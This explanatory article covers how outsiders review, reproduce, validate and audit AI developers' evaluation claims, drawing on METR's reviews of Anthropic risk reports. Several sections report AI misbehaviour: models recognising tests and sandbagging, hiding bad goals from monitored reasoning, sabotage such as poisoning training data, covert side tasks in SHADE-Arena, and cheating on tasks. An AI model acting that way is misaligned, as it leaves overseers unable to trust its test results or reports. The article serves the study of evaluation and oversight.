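# External review, independent reproduction, third-party audit and external validation of AI evaluation claims

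## What an evaluation claim asserts, and four ways outsiders can check it

An artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation claim is a statement about a model's abilities, behaviour or safety that rests on test results. The companies that develop the most capable models run many evaluations before a release and publish the results, along with conclusions about whether the model is safe to use. Because a developer has an interest in favourable results, it often adds that outsiders have checked them. This can mean that outsiders read the developer's report and judged its reasoning, ran the same test again, inspected the company's records, or tried the model on new material. Each of these activities checks a different part of an evaluation claim.

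### What developers test and publish

In its simplest form, an evaluation is a set of tasks. Software gives the model each task, stores the answers and passes them to a grader, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a second AI model. The score is usually the share of tasks solved. Developers also use less structured methods such as expert red teaming, in which specialists in a field like virology try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive.

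The results appear in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from weapons risks and cybersecurity to ordinary office work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Some tests have a numerical threshold. On two long virology tasks, which require the model to plan every step of acquiring a pathogen, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

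A card can change after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its card for GPT-6 Astra saying that it had updated some of the tests of the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its makers intend) and that an appendix now contained results on the new versions. An outsider who checked the original figures would have been checking results from tests that OpenAI has since revised.

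### The four links in a safety claim

Suppose a developer tests a new model for a dangerous skill, and the model solves 24 of 200 tasks, or 12%. This is below the developer's 20% limit for that skill, so the developer concludes that the model is safe to release. Real system cards contain many claims like this.

The model would have had to solve 16 more tasks to reach the limit. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so the conclusion is unlikely to be wrong because of which tasks were chosen. But going from "24 of 200" to "release is safe" also depends on four assumptions: that the recorded result is correct, that the test measures the skill, that the result carries over to real use, and that the company's practices are as described.

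A recorded result can be wrong for ordinary reasons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance for outside testers issued by a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of badly calibrated graders and of cloud providers that serve a model in a degraded state. It also warns of models that score points without solving the task, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. When the skill being tested is dangerous, errors that lower the score matter most, because they make the model look safer than it is. If the grader in the example had rejected 16 correct answers, the true score would be 20%.

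Anthropic's card reports scores from before and after the company updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, to support newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable here because both models score far above the human expert average of 0.221. But a shift of three or four points could move a model from just below a threshold to above it.

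A correct score may still measure something other than the intended skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, says that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Anthropic raises this doubt about one of its own tests, in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies and then assemble into a virus. The automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus. Anthropic reports the scores "for completeness" and intends to drop the test.

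The way testers run a model also affects what they measure. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer scores low regardless of its skill, so if the model in the example refused some questions, its 12% would partly reflect those refusals. Anthropic faced this problem in its weapons tests and took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual safeguards against harmful answers. The drawback is that these scores are for a different version from the one customers use.

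Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they use to calculate it. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests a rule of thumb of setting aside 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final run. In a 200-task test, the published score would then be based on only 40 to 60 tasks and have a much wider margin of error.

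External validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether a result found under test conditions holds outside them. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The campaigns targeted simulations rather than people, and the test appeared to have become too easy to tell strong models apart.

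Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reviews Anthropic's published figures for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for it. These figures concern behaviour, not skill, but a model that recognised a skill test could deliberately underperform, which researchers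 call sandbagging.

The last link concerns the developer's conduct. A score of 12% doesn't show whether the developer set its limit before or after the test, how many runs it made, or whether it released the version it tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that public information is rarely detailed enough to settle such questions, including whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

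Some claims depend mostly on the company's practices. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the two virology scores above 0.80 are consistent with that. Anthropic still judges the risk to be low because of its protections, such as filters that screen conversations in real time and security against theft of the model. Another team could rerun the virology tasks and get identical scores without learning anything about those protections. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's own framework, so the case for releasing it cannot rest on a low score either.

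The developer's conclusion holds only if all four links hold, so moderate doubt about each adds up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

### Four forms of outside check

Outsiders have a different instrument for each link.

- *External review*: outsiders judge the developer's evidence and reasoning, usually without running the tests again.
- *Independent reproduction*: another team runs the developer's test again, as nearly as possible in the same way, and compares the results.
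- *External validation*: someone checks whether a result, or the test itself, holds for data, people or settings other than those on which its makers developed it.
- *Third-party audit*: a qualified independent party gathers evidence on whether claims or practices meet stated criteria, and issues a conclusion with a stated level of confidence, the assurance level.

| Form of check | Link it mainly tests | What it would involve in the 12% example |
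|---|---|---|
| External review | The test measures the skill | Specialists read the task descriptions and judge whether a low score on them says anything about the skill |
| Independent reproduction | The recorded result is correct | Another team gives the same model the same 200 tasks and sees whether it solves about 24 |
| External validation | The result carries over to real use | Testers try the model on new tasks, or with people who work as real users would |
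| Third-party audit | The company's practices are as described | An auditor inspects records to learn when the developer set the 20% limit and which version it released |

The table shows what each form of checking mainly covers, but the forms overlap. Reviewers may object to any step in an argument, including the step from a test to real use, and an auditor may rerun a test. Each form still tends to miss a certain kind of error. Reproduction is the clearest example. If the 200 tasks measure general knowledge and not the dangerous skill, a second team that runs them faithfully will get the same 12% and the same wrong impression.

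External reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find that an argument does not follow, but they cannot discover that a number is wrong unless it conflicts with something else in the report. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of a report in which Anthropic sets out the risks of its models. The reviewers work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they wrote solely from Anthropic's report.

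### Two senses of "external"

In "external review", "external" means that the reviewers come from outside the company, while in "external validation" it means that the data or setting is new. The developer in the example could therefore validate its result externally without any outsiders, by writing 100 tasks of a different type and running its own model on them. A university team that reran the original 200 tasks would be external to the company but would add no new data.

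Writers in the field use both senses, sometimes in the same document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends clear documentation because it supports "external review", meaning scrutiny by others. The network also uses "external validity" for the match between test conditions and real use. Brundage and colleagues describe a public demand for "external validation of safety claims", by which they mean that outsiders should confirm what companies say. In that sense, an outside team's repeat of the old test could count as external validation. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "externally validated" alone who did the work or whether the data were new.

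### Three vocabularies for the same work

Between August 2025 and January 2026, an industry body, a developer and a large group of researchers each published a scheme for sorting outside checks, but their categories do not match.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, sorts checks by purpose. In *confirmation*, outsiders examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether its conclusions are well supported. They may rerun tests, review the methods, or follow the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. In *robustness*, outsiders test the model with different methods from the developer's, including deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. In *supplementation*, outside experts provide skills or working hours that the developer lacks. By the Forum's account, supplementation is less about evaluating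 safety claims than about designing special tests and adding capacity, so a company could truthfully report this kind of third-party involvement even if nobody had checked anything. The scheme leaves out broader auditing, and the Forum left matching its terms to those in existing standards for a later publication.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides external testing into three activities. In *independent evaluations*, outside groups apply their own methods to a model, often before its release. In *methodology reviews*, they assess how OpenAI measures and interprets risk. OpenAI chose such a review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company had trained the model further, as a malicious user might, to estimate the worst it could do. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked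 outsiders for recommendations on the methods and results. In *subject-matter expert probing*, specialists devise realistic tasks, try the model on them and answer a survey. Before the release of GPT-5, for example, a panel worked through biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The three categories do not include reproduction or audit.

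Brundage and colleagues distinguish types of review by the kind of question being asked. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim is true, and *assessment* covers either or both. An *audit* is a stricter assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them.

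| Form of check | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review | Confirmation (methodology review, holistic review) | Methodology review | Assessment, with no name of its own |
| Independent reproduction | Confirmation (replication testing) | No category | Verification of a test result |
| External validation | No category; overlaps with robustness | No category; overlaps with expert probing | Part of evaluation |
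| Third-party audit | Outside the scheme | No category | Audit |
| Outsiders test by methods of their own choice | Robustness | Independent evaluation | Evaluation |

Two of the mismatches can mislead a reader. "Confirmation" covers both a team that reran the test and a team that only read about it, though the second has almost no evidence on whether 24 of 200 is the right count. The International Network uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks that testers present to a model, while Brundage and colleagues also include the study of a company's organisation. Interviewing a developer's staff about its safety procedures therefore counts as evaluation only in the broader sense.

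Standards bodies have not yet settled the matter. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST that closed to comments in March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) opened another draft for comment. It is organised around a fourth set of terms, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) lists as test, evaluation, verification and validation.

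The labels matter most where an outsider's findings appear inside the developer's own document. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary of tests by METR. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). Two months earlier, METR had contributed to the card for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same terms, after ten working days of access to the model. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum would classify this work under robustness and OpenAI under independent evaluation. METR (2026) adds that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. "12%, and the limit is 20%" is a claim of that kind, and METR's name in the card is not evidence that anyone outside the company has checked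 it.

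## External review of the developer's evidence and reasoning

METR contributes its own tests to Anthropic's system cards, and it publishes external reviews of the company's claims in a separate series of documents. For these reviews, METR reads Anthropic's case that a model poses little risk, questions the staff behind it, and gives an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An external review can examine the design of a single test or the whole argument that a developer builds on the test's results.

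### Reviewing a test and reviewing an argument

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "methodology review" for outsiders' examination of how the developer designed a test. The reviewers ask whether the tasks measure an ability that leads to harm, since a set of hacking exercises, for instance, may only measure skill at puzzles. They also ask which skills and types of user the tasks leave out, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. The Forum recommends doing this early, while the designers can still change the test.

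In a holistic review, the reviewers follow the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion. The Forum lists common faults in this reasoning: treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, citing favourable data and dismissing the rest, arguing in a circle, and underestimating attackers' abilities.

For the model that solved 24 of 200 tasks, a methodology reviewer would ask whether the 200 tasks cover the dangerous skill and whether they are too hard to give any warning. A holistic reviewer could accept the test but still object that the developer never justified its 20% limit.

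OpenAI commissioned a methodology review for gpt-oss that concerned whether a malicious user could train the model further and bring it to the "High" level of biological or cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of test runs and details of its training method, and the reviewers returned structured recommendations. OpenAI changed the final training process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

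OpenAI preferred external review to having outsiders repeat the experiments, which few of them could have done properly. A less well-equipped team would probably have drawn less out of the model, and its lower score would have revealed little about the worst case. That is a good reason to avoid a weak replication, but a review doesn't supply the evidence that a strong replication would. Although the reviewers could tell OpenAI that its method didn't push the model hard enough, the scores still came from OpenAI's own runs.

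### The steps of a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes the review process for the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff draft each report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. In a full external review, Anthropic then sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board. It redacts the reviewers' copy only where the law or its legal rights require. Reviewers can ask follow-up questions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

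The reviewers must address four matters:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- whether they disagree with any key claim
- what would reduce the risks further

The reviewers also assess the passages that Anthropic removes from the public version. They describe the kind of material removed and say whether the stated reasons are good, whether Anthropic reasonably balances company secrecy against the public interest, and whether any removed passage bears on their disagreements. Under the policy, they may publish anything except confidential information.

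Anthropic calls external review an experiment. It requires a full review when a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company alongside its board, can also request a review of all or part of any report, though that review may stay private. Anthropic's executives, not the reviewers, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they normally approve the report before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the board's review.

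METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on some claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn it. METR raised no critical issues in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Under these definitions, METR can raise any number of significant issues and still agree with a report's main conclusion.

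### October 2025: the pilot

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant weaknesses in code or poison the data used to train its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR examined this argument.

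On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft, along with the redactions it planned for the public version. The team could discuss both with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also gave METR a critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not passed one of its thresholds for autonomy. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about what Apollo saw in an early version of the model.

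METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions on which it expected its assessment to depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently lower a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests at any point during training.

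Several items concerned the model's written reasoning, which it produces before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out but still act on them. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction strengthened one of METR's remaining objections, that the model could have bad goals and show very little sign of them.

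Anthropic's case relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models. To support this, the company gave METR estimates of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic later explained more of its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

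An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23. It did so partly by rewriting its report and partly by answering METR directly, so the public report does not always show why METR dropped an objection. One remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR thought current systems might conceivably manage this if the company took no precautions.

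METR agreed that the risk was low. It also found that the redactions were small, correctly marked and justified on balance, which readers of the public version could not have verified. Because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions.

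### March 2026: two versions of one report

The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and was faster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of its report on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, which METR then assessed in a second review with the same title.

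The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly, ideally in a testable form, which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published both reviews and recommends the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is sensible because METR had already helped improve the document covered by the second review, which makes that review weaker evidence of how well Anthropic reasons without outside help.

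In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first main objection to the argument was that Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Its second was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR still rated its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain" after the revision.

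METR also used evidence from outside Anthropic's material. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison was loose because it had used different infrastructure and different checks for the two models. METR also considered that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, and said it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. This record of public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

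Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. In the end, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR says it wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

### May 2026: inadequate evidence, same conclusion

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer set an upper limit on its ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

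METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the survey of Anthropic staff. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, which may have nudged them towards the reassuring answer. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research well before fully automating it.

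Anthropic also made a factual error when it reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them by direct message. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR's own March review had already repeated the error, stating that all five changed their answers to negative ones.

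As in March, METR wrote two reviews. The second accounted for changes Anthropic had not yet made and left the miscount off its list of current issues because METR expected a correction. METR again recommends the original, which lists the miscount as a significant issue.

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish the report's conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky scientific field. Saying only that METR agrees with Anthropic is therefore accurate but misleading. METR's tests are independent evaluation, and a reviewer without such tests would have had much less reason to agree. METR says that without outside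 evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues critical.

The verdict applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR noted that it did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview.

### The reviews of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again veto publication or redact the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

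METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The exact figure matters because Anthropic's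 policy sets one of its thresholds at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Although the public wording was not false, it concealed how close the estimate was to two, which outsiders could not tell without the private version.

### Comparison with journal peer review

Scientific journals rely on a similar process. Specialists read a manuscript and raise objections, usually without repeating the experiments, and the authors respond and revise. A holistic review is closest to this ordinary peer review. An early methodology review is more like a registered report, for which a journal judges a study's design before anyone collects the data.

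Anthropic's external review differs from journal peer review mainly in who has power over the result. A journal's editor chooses the referees and can reject the paper. Under its policy, Anthropic selects its own reviewers, and a negative verdict would not have prevented it from publishing its report or selling its model.

METR's reviews are more demanding than journal peer review in other respects. Its reviewers question the developer's staff and read internal documents, which journal referees seldom do. Many journals keep referees' comments private, but METR publishes its objections individually, including some that the developer has since resolved, so readers can judge the reviewers' work too.

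Peer review is also only an early check on a scientific result. Other laboratories may later repeat the experiment or build on it and find that the result does not hold. Outsiders can rarely do this with a risk report, because much of the evidence comes from internal systems and confidential data. If the reviewers miss an error, there may be nobody else who can find it.

### What reviewers take on trust

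Reviewers can point out faulty reasoning, missing evidence and overconfident wording. Even if they find the argument sound, its conclusion is only as reliable as the facts the developer supplied.

METR's reviews of Anthropic uncovered several factual problems, each through information that Anthropic provided. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure after METR asked for details, and it told METR about the missing survey answer. The March review discussed Anthropic's results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than the reported scores. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic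 also disclosed that an automated scan for tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that methodology reviewers cannot catch mistakes in carrying out a test, and that holistic reviewers see documents describing how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such difference. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. METR's reviews did not cover those filters, so METR did not overlook the problem. But anyone who reviewed only a written description of the filters during those eleven months could not have discovered it.

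These are ordinary errors by a company that was willing to disclose them. A dishonest developer would be much harder to catch. When METR released its October 2025 review, it said it had needed to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

### Whether checklists and interviews solve the problem

METR used the assurance checklist and the employee interviews to try to depend less on trust. With the checklist, a developer that might have left a problem unmentioned must either disclose it or make a false statement in writing. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which would put many people in a position to challenge a false one. The correction about training pressure shows that specific questions can uncover an honest mistake.

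That success depended on Anthropic rechecking and reporting what it found. A company that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer. Several items on the checklist also cover only what the developer knows, such as whether there are "no known reasons" to think that test results are misleading. A company that has never looked for a problem can truthfully confirm this. Because METR could publish only the questions, outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's answers with what they learn later.

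Interviews with employees could expose a developer's lie, but one interview is far too few. If a fifth of the relevant employees know that an answer is false and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would expose the lie 20% of the time, and ten interviews would expose it about 89% of the time. The real chances could be lower, because employees who volunteer at their employer's request are not a random sample. Interviews also can't reveal a mistake that the whole staff believes.

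Reviewers would do better with evidence that the developer did not prepare for them, such as training logs, internal messages and raw test results. METR has moved towards using such evidence, both in the assessment behind its November review and in its own risk assessments, such as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Greater access makes reviewers, but not the public, less dependent on the developer's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers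 have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see.

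## Independent reproduction of a test result

A team that reproduces a test gets a second score to compare with the reported one, which a reviewer can't get by questioning the developer. How strongly a match supports the reported score depends on how much of the original test the team reused, what it changed, and how much two honestly obtained scores can differ by chance.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

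The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms:

- *Repeatability*: researchers can reliably repeat their own result.
- *Reproducibility*: an independent group gets the same result using the authors' own artifacts, such as their software, scripts and data.
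- *Replicability*: an independent group gets the same result using artifacts that it developed completely independently.

Until 2020, ACM used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that its Publications Board swapped them to match the usage of other sciences. A "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper therefore means that the second team used the authors' artifacts.

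*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. ACM distinguishes the two by who built the tools, while the Academies distinguish them by whether the data are new. In the running example, suppose a second team writes its own testing software but uses the developer's 200 tasks. Under the Academies' definitions, this is not replication, because the tasks are old, and not quite reproduction, because the code is new. Under ACM's, it is closer to replication.

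In many cases, the Academies expect a reproduced computation to match the original down to the last digit. AI tests rarely meet that standard, because most models generate text partly at random and give different answers on different runs. A superseded version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* has a more practical rule. The results must agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims.

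### From rescoring to fresh tasks

A second team can repeat more or less of an AI test, and each grade of reproduction can find different errors.

| Grade | What the second team reuses | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring saved outputs | The tasks and the model's original answers | A faulty grader, a miscount |
| Rerunning the same code | The tasks, the software and the grader | A lucky run, an unreported setting, a different model version |
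| Rebuilding the test from its description | The tasks and the published method | A bug in the original software, a step that the description leaves out |
| Running the test on fresh tasks of the same kind | The recipe for making the tasks | A score inflated because the model had already seen the tasks |

Rescoring saved answers is the easiest way to check a result, and it is often enough. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, and in January 2026 it found faults with two of the hardest ones. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch rescored its saved answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other fault was in the problem statement, which made the saved answers useless. Epoch had to give the corrected problem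 to every model that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved it.

Rebuilding a test is much harder than rerunning one. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, with each target and its tolerance fixed in advance. Where code, data and trained models had been released, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate fell to 27% where agents had to train the model themselves and to 15% where they had to write the code from the paper.

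These rates partly measure the agents' own shortcomings, since a reproduction can fail because the second team made a mistake. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, and in 63 of the 400 runs the agent wrote out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A 2019 effort cited by Salunkhe and colleagues did far better, reproducing 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

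Running a test on new tasks made by the same method is close to external validation. It can show that a model did well only because the original tasks were in its training data. But if the method produces tasks that don't test the intended skill, the new tasks won't test it either.

### What the second team must hold fixed

A model's score depends on the set-up in which it was tested, and several parts of that set-up can change the score a lot. A second team therefore has to copy the set-up to check a developer's score.

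- *Model version.* Developers sometimes test a version that they never release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, found that OpenAI's released o3 model did significantly worse than the preview from December 2024.
- *Prompts.* The wording of the instructions now matters little on simple tests. For Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Prompts can have a large effect when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools.
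- *Tools.* The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Epoch AI reports that a different scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.
- *Computing budget.* A model that may reason for longer usually solves more. In November 2025, Epoch raised its FrontierMath token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) tenfold because models increasingly hit the limit, and then reran a selection of recent models.
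- *Number of attempts.* If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A developer that counts the best of ten tries will report a much higher score than a second team that allows one.
- *Scoring.* Where a second AI model does the grading, the choice of that model can noticeably change the result.

Equipment and connections also affect results. Anthropic notes that if a test gives the model's workspace no spare memory, a brief spike in memory use can shut it down and fail a task the model would otherwise have solved. When Epoch ran Grok 4 on the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems, connection errors affected eight of them, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong under its rules. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on one test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one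 that many outsiders use.

Testers sometimes have reason to change a test instead of copying it exactly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to keep the scoring constant in every comparison, but to adapt prompts to the model when they want to learn the most it can do. If a second team in the 12% example used better prompts and got 22%, its result would undermine the safety conclusion, because the model can exceed the 20% limit, but it would not show that the developer recorded its own result wrongly.

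### When two scores agree

Two runs seldom give exactly the same score, even with an identical set-up. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* of *n* tasks. For the developer's result, it is √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 2.3 percentage points.

Suppose the second team's run solves 30 tasks, or 15%. The standard error of that score is about 2.5 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2.3² + 2.5²), or about 3.4 points. The difference of 3 points is smaller than that, so the results agree.

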